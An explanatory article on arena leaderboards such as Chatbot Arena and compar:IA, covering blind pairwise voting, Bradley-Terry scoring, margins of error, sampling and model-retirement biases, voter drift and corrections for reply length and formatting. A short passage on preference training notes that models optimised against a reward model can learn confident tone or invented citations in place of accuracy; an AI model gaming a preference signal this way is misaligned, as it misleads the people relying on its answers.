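# Arena leaderboards: ranking chatbots by the votes of the people who use them

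## What arena voting is and who casts the votes

An arena leaderboard is a public ranking of chatbots based on the votes of the people who use them. A visitor types a request, two chatbots answer it without showing their names, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operators combine large numbers of these votes into a list with the most preferred chatbot at the top. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. Developers quote their positions on these lists in advertising and study the votes to learn what people like.

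The largest arena is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

Suppose a tenant wants help with a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She opens Chatbot Arena and types her request, called a prompt, in her own words. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the platform, explains that the founders offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted the variety of requests that people bring from real life. The site draws two models and shows their replies side by side without naming them. LMArena said in June 2025 that new models and highly ranked ones are drawn more often than the rest.

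If she knows which letter she would rather send, she can vote at once. If she doesn't, she can write again, perhaps to ask for a firmer tone, and both models reply. She keeps the same pair of models until she votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). She can vote that A is better, B is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The last option lets her record that neither letter is fit to send, which a tie would not show. Once she votes, the site reveals the two models' names and draws a new pair for her next prompt, even if she stays in the same chat. The prompt, the two replies and the vote make up one battle.

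The operators count a vote towards the ranking only if the user cast it before seeing the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* describes two other ways to use the site: comparing two models chosen by name, and talking to a single model without voting. The operators collect the prompts from both for research but keep them out of the rankings. A model can also reveal its identity during a battle, for instance by mentioning the company that made it, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that contained names such as GPT or Anthropic.

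Chiang and colleagues asked voters to choose between two replies because thousands of strangers cannot share a grading scheme, and a choice doesn't need one. A mark out of ten would carry more information, but one person might give a seven to a reply that another would give a nine.

Early battles were short. Up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, where a turn is one prompt and the replies to it, so at least about 70% of conversations ended after the first turn. The average reply was 269 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 200 English words. A typical vote at that time therefore compared two fairly brief answers to a single prompt. The platform has since added modes for coding, images and long multi-step tasks, and the old averages may not describe these well.

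### Why researchers built it, and how it grew

In the spring of 2023, the success of ChatGPT had set off a rush of openly available chatbots, and researchers had no good way to compare them. The usual tests, called benchmarks, took questions from academic datasets and used a program to check the answers. This works for arithmetic, but nobody can easily write a program that decides which of two versions of a tenant's letter is better. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted to fill this gap, as they explained in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that announced the platform. They also wanted a system that could handle many models and rank a new one after relatively few trials. The Elo ratings used in competitive chess already did this, so they adopted them and later switched to a closely related statistical method.

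A year later Chiang and colleagues added that any fixed question set can become contaminated. Its questions get into the text on which developers train, and a model may then score well because it has already seen the answers. A live site gets new questions every day. The founders granted that fixed tests are cheap and repeatable. An arena is not repeatable, since nobody can rerun last month with the same visitors asking the same things. LMArena reported that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh and concluded that no model can predict what it will face. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the other 30% are not fresh and a developer can learn what sort of reply voters like without foreseeing any prompt.

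The first leaderboard covered nine models and about 4,700 votes from a single week. Vicuna, a model built by the arena's founders at LMSYS, the research collective behind the project, ranked first. By January 2024 the arena had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. That September the team moved it to its own website, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave greater independence as a reason. In 2025 the team turned the arena into a company, which now sells evaluations to AI developers. The company dropped the "LM" (for language model) from the arena's name in January 2026, saying the platform had outgrown it.

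In *$100M in eight months*, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos reported in June 2026 that the whole platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of the conversations without votes took place in the mode that has no voting, and LMArena has told visitors not to feel any pressure to vote when they are unsure, so only some visitors vote. The platform total also includes votes on images, video and web design. The ranking for ordinary text chat is much smaller, with 9,241,799 votes on 427 models listed on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

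### The people who vote

Voters are not paid, which LMArena counts as a strength. It argues that unpaid votes come from real interest and that the site draws experts whom labelling firms (companies that recruit people to annotate data for AI developers) could not hire. The argument has some merit, since volunteers have no quota to rush through. But they also have other reasons to vote. Chiang and colleagues expected free access to the newest models to attract people, and voting in a battle reveals which models the visitor has been talking to. None of these motives guarantees that voters read carefully. When the founders wanted to test a method for spotting odd behaviour, they were able to pick out by hand 25 users whose input was repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" repeated a hundred times.

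The founders expected these volunteers to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who like to try the latest models, and they listed this as a limitation in their paper. The company's later descriptions are broader. Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", while its company profile lists builders, researchers and creative professionals. All of these are the operators' impressions and aren't based on a count of voters. The founders' version deserves somewhat more weight, if only because they were admitting a weakness in their own work.

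The prompts are indirect evidence of who votes. Chiang and colleagues used software to sort them by topic and got 600 clusters, the largest holding only about 1% of the total. There were clusters for poetry, travel plans, film recommendations, database queries, and running parallel processes in C and C++. This is consistent with a broad public that includes many programmers.

Visitors wrote in more than 100 languages, but 77% of the early conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Rankings for single languages can therefore rest on few votes per model. On 21 December 2025, the French list in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes spread over 178 models. The top model had 179 votes, and by the operators' own margin of error its true position could be anywhere from 1st to 38th.

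French officials have built their own arena, and the way it finds voters affects what they ask and how the models rank. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, described a free public service that began in October 2024 and uses the same blind comparison. Users need no account and are not paid. By February 2026 it had more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Schools and universities use it a great deal, and the team expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. The prompts reflect this use, with almost a third about science, technology and education. Termignon and colleagues warn that the mix of prompts and the self-selection of users affect their ranking, which they call indicative rather than definitive.

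The same warning applies to Chatbot Arena. Its scores reflect the preferences of the people who choose to vote, and frequent voters have more influence because the site lets anyone vote as many times as they like. In the early data, about 90,000 users produced about 243,000 battles, an average of 2.7 each, but some users cast 50 votes or more.

### Judging one's own conversation and judging someone else's

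The tenant is a voting user, meaning she wrote the prompt, read the replies and cast the vote. Outside raters, who are usually paid, judge replies in conversations that other people had, so they know different things than voting users do. They supply much of the other human judgement that goes into AI development.

The tenant knows what she wanted, and she knows that the boiler has been out for nine days, that the landlord is touchy, and that she hopes to renew the lease in spring. She may have typed none of this, so an outside rater, who sees only the text, has to guess whether a stern or a friendly letter would suit her better. But she may know little about tenancy law, and if one of the letters cites a regulation that does not exist, she could well prefer it for sounding firm. A rater with a search engine, a few minutes and some legal training would be more likely to notice that the regulation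 is made up.

Chiang and colleagues used outside raters to check their voters. They gave Berkeley graduate students 160 past battles with the model names removed and asked them to fact-check the replies with search engines and similar resources. Each battle took three to five minutes. Even so, two students who judged the same battles disagreed on 10% of them in one set and 21% in another. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this disagreement to prompts with no single right answer, where a judge could make a case for either reply. On those prompts, the voting user knows something the students couldn't find by searching, because the answer depends on what she wanted.

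Raters also tend to follow written instructions, which may tell them, for example, to put accuracy ahead of charm. Voting users get none, and LMArena tells them that it is fine for everyone to vote differently. The replies also address the voting user personally. If one of the letters comes with a compliment on her patience, the compliment is for her, whereas a rater reads it as a remark to a stranger. Neither of them knows whether the letter will get the landlord to fix the boiler. She votes before sending it, so her vote records only how good it looked.

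Some paid raters also judge their own conversations. For a well-known 2022 dataset, the AI company Anthropic hired people to talk with its models and choose between the replies as they went. By Chiang and colleagues' count, 143 people produced nearly 339,000 conversations, an average of more than 2,300 each. Like arena visitors, these workers knew what they had typed, but a visitor who asks about a broken boiler has to live with the results of the answer, while a paid worker does not.

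### How preferences train a model

Developers also use comparisons between replies to train chatbots, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. The developers then use those comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score millions of replies in place of human judges. The chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, because a reward model is reliable only on replies that resemble the ones it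 learned from.

A later method, direct preference optimization, doesn't use the reward model. It adjusts the chatbot so that the preferred reply in each pair becomes more probable relative to the other.

Either way, the training aims at what judges chose, as a proxy for what would have served them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Among ordinary replies, the ones people prefer may well be the better ones most of the time. But if judges also slightly favor a confident tone, a reward model will learn that preference, and training hard for a high score from that model can produce confidence in place of accuracy.

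Developers can use arena votes directly in preference training. Termignon and colleagues offer the French data for this purpose. They surveyed people who had requested access to it, and about a third of the 25 who answered had used it to train models. Chatbot Arena's operators said in April 2025, in LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*, that they shared 20% of their data with the companies whose models they rank. Arena's *How It Works* still says that some of visitors' feedback goes to developers to help them build better models "for people like you".

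## Turning votes into a ranking

To rank the models, the operators turn millions of votes into one score per model. The simplest score would be the share of battles each model wins, but models don't all face the same opponents. A model that wins 55% of its battles against the best chatbots is probably stronger than one that wins 65% against the worst. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who audited the platform in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, add that ranking by win rate would require every model to play every other.

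### From odds to points

Chatbot Arena uses a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a strength, which is a positive number, and the ratio of two strengths gives the odds in a battle between them. If model A has strength 2 and model B has strength 1, voters should prefer A twice for every time they prefer B. As a formula:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

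Odds of this kind can be multiplied. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, then A should beat C at six to one, or in about 86% of battles, even if the two have never been compared directly. The ranking depends heavily on this property. The 427 models on the text list form about 91,000 possible pairs, and some can never be compared directly because one model was removed from the site before the other was added.

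Adding is easier than multiplying, so the operators put strengths on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess. A model's Arena score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. The formula then becomes:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the decided votes between them. A 200-point lead means 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%, or odds of ten to one. Adding 500 to every score would leave every predicted win rate the same, so a score of 1527 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

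### Fitting the strengths to the votes

The operators can't observe a model's strength directly, so they look for the set of strengths that best fits the votes. For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each vote. A program adjusts the strengths until the combined probability of all the votes is as high as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If a model's predicted number of wins is 5,000 but it won 5,200, the program raises its strength. When the program finishes, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

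The formula covers only wins and losses, so the operators count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. This brings scores closer together. Suppose A wins 50 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20. Without the ties, A wins 62.5% of the votes, a lead of 89 points. With the ties split, A's share is 60% and its lead falls to 70 points.

The rule for "both bad" votes is less clear. The operators' 2023 post on their ranking method explains how ties are counted but doesn't mention "both bad" votes, and neither does their later announcement of the ranking code. Outside researchers have made different choices. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model, while Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) excluded these votes in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues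 studied, from May 2023 to August 2024, 17.0% were "both bad" and 18.7% were ties.

### Why the operators dropped running scores

The first leaderboards used Elo ratings. After each battle, the program compares the result with the one expected from the two scores, then changes both scores in proportion to the difference. A setting called K limits the size of each change. Chess ratings need this game-by-game updating because players improve and decline, so recent games should count more.

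The drawback is that the order of the battles affects the result. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A ends on 998.5 and B on 1001.5. If B wins first, the scores are swapped, even though each model has one win and one loss either way.

The operators noticed this variability soon after launch. Arena explained in late 2023 that they first tried to find a K that kept scores stable and still let new models climb quickly. They then shuffled the battles into 1,000 different orders and combined the resulting scores. That gave a steady ranking, but the margins of error were too wide because they measured how much the running tally varied. The operators then replaced the running tally with a single Bradley-Terry fit over all the votes. They reasoned that, unlike with chess players, the site holds the full record of every battle and most models do not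 change after release.

The new scores were close to the old ones and the order was almost the same, so the gain was mainly in the margins of error. The change also has a theoretical basis, since a single fit settles on the models' true strengths, if those exist, while a running score never does (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, 2024). But a single fit gives a vote from a model's first week the same weight as one from its last.

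### Which models meet

The operators also choose which models to pair. A battle between the best and worst models on the list adds little information because its result is nearly certain. When collecting the early data, the operators therefore concentrated votes on models of similar strength.

Chiang and colleagues later proposed a more exact rule that draws each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of votes, so early votes reduce it far more than late ones. Under this rule, the site would draw a pair with ten votes over 900 times as often as an equally variable pair with a thousand.

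According to Singh and colleagues, the site did not follow this rule in practice. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and calculated, for each developer, the largest share of a day's battles that any one of its models took part in. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the small company Reka. These are daily peaks from a sample of only about 65 battles a day, so they probably overstate the usual shares, but the differences between developers are still large.

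Arena disputed some of the paper's counts, putting the share of open models at 40.9% against the critics' 8.8%. Much of the gap seems to come from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose developers publish only the trained weights. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

LMArena's September 2025 policy still favoured new and highly ranked models when choosing which to show, partly to give visitors a good experience (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026, Arena by default gave models roughly equal chances of being chosen, with adjustments.

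To stop these choices from tilting the ranking, the program gives more weight to votes on rare pairs. If one pair has been compared 1,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the second counts ten times as much. The scores then estimate what the ranking would be if all pairs were compared equally often. The weights matter because the Bradley-Terry formula is only an approximation. If it were exact, any mix of pairs would eventually lead to the same strengths. The weights also make the scores less certain, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reports wider margins of error after an improved version of the weighting was introduced.

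LMArena overstates what this correction does when it claims that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling. The mathematics that Chiang and colleagues give for estimating each pair's win rate requires every pair to have some chance of being compared. A retired model has no chance of being compared with a new one, so there are no votes between them to reweight.

### Reading the list of 23 November 2026

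IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published the top of the text ranking on 23 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520. A gap of 7 points means that Carbon should win about 51% of decided votes between them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501, and Carbon should win about 54% of decided votes against it. If ties and "both bad" votes count as half a win and are as common as they were in 2024, these shares are slightly higher, perhaps 52% and 56%, but Opus would still win nearly half of its decided votes against Carbon.

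Each score comes with a margin of error, and its rough size follows from the formula. In a battle between well-matched models, each vote is close to a coin toss, so after n votes the uncertainty in a model's win rate is 0.5 divided by the square root of n. Near 50%, one extra point of score adds about 0.144 percentage points to the win rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error:

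standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 681 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The table compares this rule with the published intervals for six of the top ten models.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Published interval | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 | 4,262 | ±10 | ±10.4 |
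| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 | 27,193 | ±5 | ±4.1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 | 5,555 | ±9 | ±9.1 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 | 45,315 | ±4 | ±3.2 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 | 84,188 | ±3 | ±2.3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 | 64,074 | ±4 | ±2.7 |

The rule works well for models with few votes but gives intervals that are too narrow for models with many. It treats the opponents' scores as exact and ignores the noise added by giving rare pairs extra weight. Ties have the opposite effect, because they add less variance than wins or losses. The close match in the first row is therefore partly luck.

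The margin of error for the gap between two models combines both models' margins. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, plus or minus about 11, so its true win rate against Argon could be anywhere from 49% to 53%. The list therefore doesn't show which of them is better. The gap between first and tenth is 26 points, also plus or minus about 11, so that lead is real but small.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many votes. Distinguishing a 7-point gap from chance would take about 19,000 votes per model. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other, and separating two models that close would take about 230,000 votes each, far more than any model in the top ten had. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which dropping a handful of votes changed which model came first.

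Arena now prints a plain rank and a rank spread beside each score. The spread runs from the best to the worst place the model could hold given every model's interval. On the rounded figures above, Carbon's spread runs from first to third and Claude Opus 4.7's starts at third. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so under a literal reading of that rule the first and tenth models are tied, even though their intervals are 12 points apart. The spread shows how uncertain a rank is, but two models' scores and intervals are a better guide to whether one beats the other.

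The confidence intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. Chiang and colleagues chose a kind of interval that stays valid when the Bradley-Terry formula is only roughly right, because it is based on how much the votes themselves vary. The intervals can't correct for a change in the voters or their prompts, or for a developer who tested several versions and published only the best score.

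### Models that change under the same name

A single strength per model makes sense only if the model stays the same. Developers often update a chatbot without changing its name, so the operators try to tie each entry to a dated version. In 2023, they split the record of OpenAI's GPT-4, previously counted as one model, into its March and June versions. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. The 49-point gap means the March version should win about 57% of decided votes between the two.

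Many users were complaining at the time that GPT-4 had got worse, and this seemed to confirm it. The operators suggested instead that the visitors or their prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the March version might have benefited from leaving the site before it could face several newer models. They put the March version back into battles, including some against the June version, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. That made a real difference in quality more likely, though 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of more than 20 points either way.

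The same split for the smaller GPT-3.5 gave 1106 for March and 1112 for June, so an update doesn't always change a score much. But a company can change a hosted model without announcing it, and the leaderboard's operators would have no direct way of knowing.

### Prompts and voters that change

A model's strength is an average over the prompts people submit. Suppose A wins 60% of coding battles against B and 45% of all others. If a fifth of the prompts are about code, A wins 48% overall and ranks below B. If that share later doubles, A wins 51% and ranks above B, even though neither model has changed. A single fit to the votes from both periods may not describe either period accurately.

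Voters can change as well. To measure this, Chen and colleagues took the operators' public record of battles up to August 2024 and kept only those between models with fixed versions, such as dated releases or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. They compared each pair with itself over time, so that differences in quality between pairs could not affect the result.

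The share of "both bad" votes on the same pair of models averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It went up in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters seem to have raised their expectations as better models arrived. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet visitors rejected both replies about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of battles) as in May 2023 (19.4%).

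Chen and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. Controlling for the language, difficulty and length of prompts barely changed the trend, which also appeared for easy English prompts. The arrival of fussier voters doesn't fully explain it either, because among 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month, identified by network address, the same voter's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher in their first vote.

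The more important result for a ranking built on comparisons is that voters' choices between two replies hardly changed. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about two-thirds of the decided votes, and any drift was probably less than 2 percentage points in either direction. Choices were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and then only partly recovered. There were few votes in that period, so the fall may not mean much.

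Rising standards could still affect scores through "both bad" votes. If each one counts as half a win for both models, a growing share of them brings the models' scores closer together. For example, if a model wins 66.7% of decided votes and ties in another 19% of all votes, an increase in "both bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% shrinks its lead from about 77 points to about 68, even though voters prefer it to its rival as much as before. If the operators leave those votes out, the lead falls only from about 92 points to about 89.

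The study is limited by its data, which end in August 2024 and don't include the text of prompts or replies. Prompts may therefore have become harder in ways the available labels miss, and several people may share one network address. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a set of unchanged models in the battles as a reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for the 18 most-judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

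### Models that leave

The formula can compare two models that were never matched only if a chain of shared opponents links them. If the list splits into two groups with no battles between them, the votes can't determine how one group ranks against the other. Moondra and colleagues found a small case of this among Italian creative-writing prompts. Voters had preferred one of Meta's Llama 4 models to a small version of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's o3 to a model from Amazon. The fit put all four in a single order, even though nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

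Retiring models weakens these links. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models they counted between January 2024 and April 2025 had almost or entirely stopped appearing in battles without notice to their developers. The official list of retired models had 47 names. About 64% of the silent removals were open-weight or open-source models. Some of the researchers had a stake in this because they had submitted models from the AI company Cohere, an experience they said led them to the study.

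Singh and colleagues argue that such removals break the assumptions behind the ranking, and in a case they simulated, removing one model partway through reordered the others. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose A beats B in 52% of their battles, A and C are even, and B beats C 60% of the time. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly. If the site runs 600 battles, 200 for each pair, the best fit puts B about 14 points ahead of A, because B does so well against C. If the site instead retires C halfway through and runs only battles between A and B after that, those two meet 400 times and the other pairs 100 times each. The best fit then puts A about 5 points ahead, even though neither the voters' tastes nor the models have changed.

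Giving extra weight to rare pairs would undo this reversal, because the three pairs would again have equal influence. It couldn't help if a fourth model, D, had arrived after C left. C would still have a score, but no votes would compare it directly with D, so if D happened to be good at beating C, its score wouldn't reflect that. Extra weight also doesn't help if C's votes came from a time when visitors asked different things.

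In its September 2025 policy, LMArena reserved the right to retire a model, for instance when a newer one in the same series exists or when several developers offer better models for less money. It also said it now records every retired model in a public list. The list addresses the complaint that models were retired silently, but it doesn't restore the missing battles.

### One order for everyone

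A single list also rests on the assumption that everyone's votes reflect the same underlying order. Moondra and colleagues tested this on a public dataset with 89,193 decided votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes, then a separate ranking to each language, language family, type of task and combination of these that had at least 50 votes, for 389 rankings in total.

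The single ranking predicted individual votes poorly. It gave the winner a probability of 70% or more in only about one vote in ten. Of the decided votes, 72% cancelled out, with each vote for A over B matched by another for B over A. Rankings fitted to one language separated the models much more sharply. The top five models on the global list moved 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. One of those five, xAI's Grok 4, ranked last of the 52 models among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

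Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading and propose replacing it with a small set of rankings. They report that five rankings could account for more than 96% of votes at an error threshold where the global ranking accounts for 21%.

Several of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Votes cancel whenever two models are close, even if all voters share the same tastes. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, as a typical gap of about 100 points predicts, B's 36% cancel an equal number of A's, so 72% of the votes cancel. That gap would produce the reported figure without any disagreement between groups. The paper also understates what the scores predict. It says a 50-point gap gives the higher-rated model a 53% chance of winning, but the chance is 57% on the platform's scale, because the paper's calculation used a different base for the logarithm.

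A more basic problem with the 96% figure is that a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it well enough, and Moondra and colleagues pick that ranking after seeing the vote. Two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between the models would cover every vote this way, even if people had voted at random. The five rankings include one for Dutch creative prompts and one for Japanese mathematics, and nothing shows that the voters these rankings cover have much in common with either group. Moondra and colleagues also scored each group's ranking on the votes they had fitted it to. With 52 models and sometimes only 50 votes, such a ranking can fit chance results very closely, so a model's last place in a small language family may mean little.

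Language groups still separated the models more than randomly chosen groups did, which is some evidence that language affects which model people prefer. This is also plausible because a chatbot can write well in English and badly in Hausa. A fair test would fit each language's ranking on some of its votes and check it against the rest. Until someone does that, an Arabic speaker has good reason to doubt that a mostly English ranking applies to her, but the small Arabic list may not be a better guide.

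## Measuring how length, formatting and tone affect votes

A ranking fitted to votes reflects everything about a reply that makes people choose it, including its length and layout. Suppose the tenant's two letters make the same points, but one has a heading, bold type and a cheerful closing note. If she votes for that one, its model's score rises as much as if the letter had contained a better legal argument.

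In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people who had used them expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published that August, tried to explain both results with a method called style control.

### How style control works

Style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. For each battle, a program counts the tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists in both replies. Models write the last three in Markdown, typing symbols such as asterisks that the site displays as formatting.

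The program then expresses the difference between the two replies as a fraction of their total:

relative difference = (count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

The relative difference is 0 if the counts are equal and lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the total makes the same gap matter less between long replies. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 between replies of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between replies of 520 and 500. The program also divides each feature by its standard deviation, the typical size of the relative difference across all battles, so that the features are comparable.

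Each feature then gets its own coefficient:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (length coefficient × length difference) + (similar terms for headers, bold and lists)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the strengths are on the same scale. The program fits the strengths and coefficients to the votes at the same time. The length coefficient is the same for every model and prompt.

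The fit can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because each model's replies vary in length. Each model's strength accounts for how often it usually wins. If models tend to win more than usual when their replies are longer than usual compared with their rivals', length gets a positive coefficient. The strengths are then estimates of how the models would do if their replies did not differ in any of the counted features.

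For example, suppose a model's replies are always twice as long as its rivals' and it wins 58% of its decided votes, a lead of 56 points. If length accounts for 41 of those points in the fit, the model's remaining lead is 15 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of the time.

The same technique can correct for other influences on votes. LMArena's public ranking code, announced in *Arena-Rank*, has a general option for adding them as features. In May 2026 LMArena used this option on a new source of votes. The site had begun turning a tenth of its single-model chats into battles, and in these battles voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. LMArena added one term for each bias. Correcting for position is uncontroversial, since no reply is better for being on the left. It is much less clear that length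 and layout should be corrected for.

### Length

LMSYS reported a length coefficient of 0.249 in 2024. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the model for the arena's operators with emojis and tone included, and got a length coefficient of 0.2381 (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). A few months later, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable.

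The published formula adds the style terms directly to the log-odds, so each coefficient is the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation in that style feature. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA, describes the method in the same way. A coefficient of 0.2381 therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.27. Multiplying the coefficient by 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) converts it to 41 points on the leaderboard's scale.

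A reply twice as long as its rival has a relative difference of one third, whatever the starting length. To convert this into points, we need the standard deviation of the relative difference, which neither LMSYS nor Chen, Chiang and colleagues reported. If it was also about one third, meaning that a typical battle had one reply about twice as long as the other, doubling the length added 41 points, and the longer reply would win about 56% of decided votes against an otherwise equal rival. If it was 0.25, the gain would be 55 points and the win rate 58%, and if it was 0.4, they would be 34 points and 55%. The gain can't be below 14 points, because a quantity that stays between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 1. For comparison, 26 points separated the first and tenth models on the list of 23 November 2026.

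The formula also gives diminishing returns to length. A reply twice as long as its rival has a relative difference of about 0.33, and one four times as long has 0.6.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, found a similar preference on its own arena. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare a reply from their current model with one from a model whose identity is hidden. The reply on the left won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These win rates don't account for which models wrote the long replies, so they overstate the effect of length if stronger models also write more.

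In the French data, extra length seems to matter most when replies are short. Zilinskas and colleagues split their battles at the median reply length of 691 tokens. In the battles with shorter replies, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival had 44.6% higher odds of winning. In those with longer replies, the odds were only 6.3% higher. They standardised the plain difference in tokens instead of the relative difference, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the Chatbot Arena coefficients.

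### Formatting and vocabulary

Longer replies tend to contain more headers, lists and bold type, so the estimate for any one feature depends on which others are in the fitted model. The table shows the Chatbot Arena coefficients from three fits.

| Feature | Formatting only, 2024 | Length and formatting, 2024 | With emojis and tone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
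| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | – | – | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.0034 |

When LMSYS left length out of its regression, lists seemed to matter a good deal. Adding length cut their coefficient by almost three quarters, while adding formatting lowered the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249. In the 2025 fit, one standard deviation more headers added 5 points, and the same increase in lists or bold added even less. On these numbers, most of the apparent appeal of formatting on Chatbot Arena came from the length of the replies.

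Formatting kept more of its association with winning in the French study, the most detailed of the three. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 decisive votes in French and fitted their main formatting model to 137,113 of them, covering 116 chatbots. They measured only the text on screen when the user voted, which matters because 11% of conversations continued after the vote. When the model included only the five formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning. After they added length and several measures of language, this fell to 11.0%, or about 18 rating points. The same increase in headers went with 6.8% higher odds, and lists no longer had a clear effect.

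The French team also measured how varied a reply's vocabulary was. They moved a 50-word window through the text and calculated the share of distinct words in each window. Unlike a simple count of distinct words, this measure barely depends on the reply's length. One standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points, the largest clear effect in the study. The increase was 11.7% when the team left out common words such as articles, and 13.3% when they left out capitalised words, which are mostly names. The estimates for variety and bold changed least when the team changed the statistical model.

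The vocabulary result may reflect the content of replies rather than voters' admiration for a rich style. A reply that gets into the specifics of tenancy law uses more distinct words than one that repeats general advice. Zilinskas and colleagues make a similar point about topic-specific language. The standard readability formulas they used, which are closer to what people usually mean by clear writing, added very little.

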